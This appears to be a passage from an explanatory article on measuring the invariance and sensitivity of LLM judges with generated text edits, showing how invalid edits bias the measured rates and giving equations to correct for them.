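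Like the contaminated padding in the study of scientific claims, these faulty edits cost a better judge more invariance.

| Judge | True S | Measured S | True R | Measured R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 0.95 | 0.885 | 0.70 | 0.635 |
| A nearly perfect judge | 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.95 | 0.856 |
| A judge that ignores every edit | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The real difference in invariance between the first two judges shrinks from four points to about one.

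Some generated edits are valid but too easy to detect, because none of SANE's three conditions requires the change to be small. If a model adds a whole insulting sentence where a tester wanted one altered word, the test will overstate the judge's sensitivity to subtle changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* addresses this by labelling each test with the severity measured in the finished text instead of the severity requested from the model.

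People don't have to check every pair to correct the rates. If a is the share of supposedly verdict-preserving edits that really change the correct verdict, and b is the share of supposedly verdict-changing edits that really preserve it, then

measured S = (1 − a)S + a(1 − R),

measured R = (1 − b)R + b(1 − S).

A tester who knows a and b can solve these two equations for the true S and R. The tester has to estimate a and b from a random sample of all the pairs, because invalid pairs are overrepresented among the violations and checking only those would make the estimates too high. If people check 100 pairs of one kind and find 10 invalid, the true share is probably between 6% and 17%, and the corrected rates should reflect that uncertainty. The correction also assumes that the judge reacts to an accidental change as readily as to an intended one. Accidental changes may well be subtler. If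 they are, the judge will miss more of them, and the measured S will be less biased than the formula implies.
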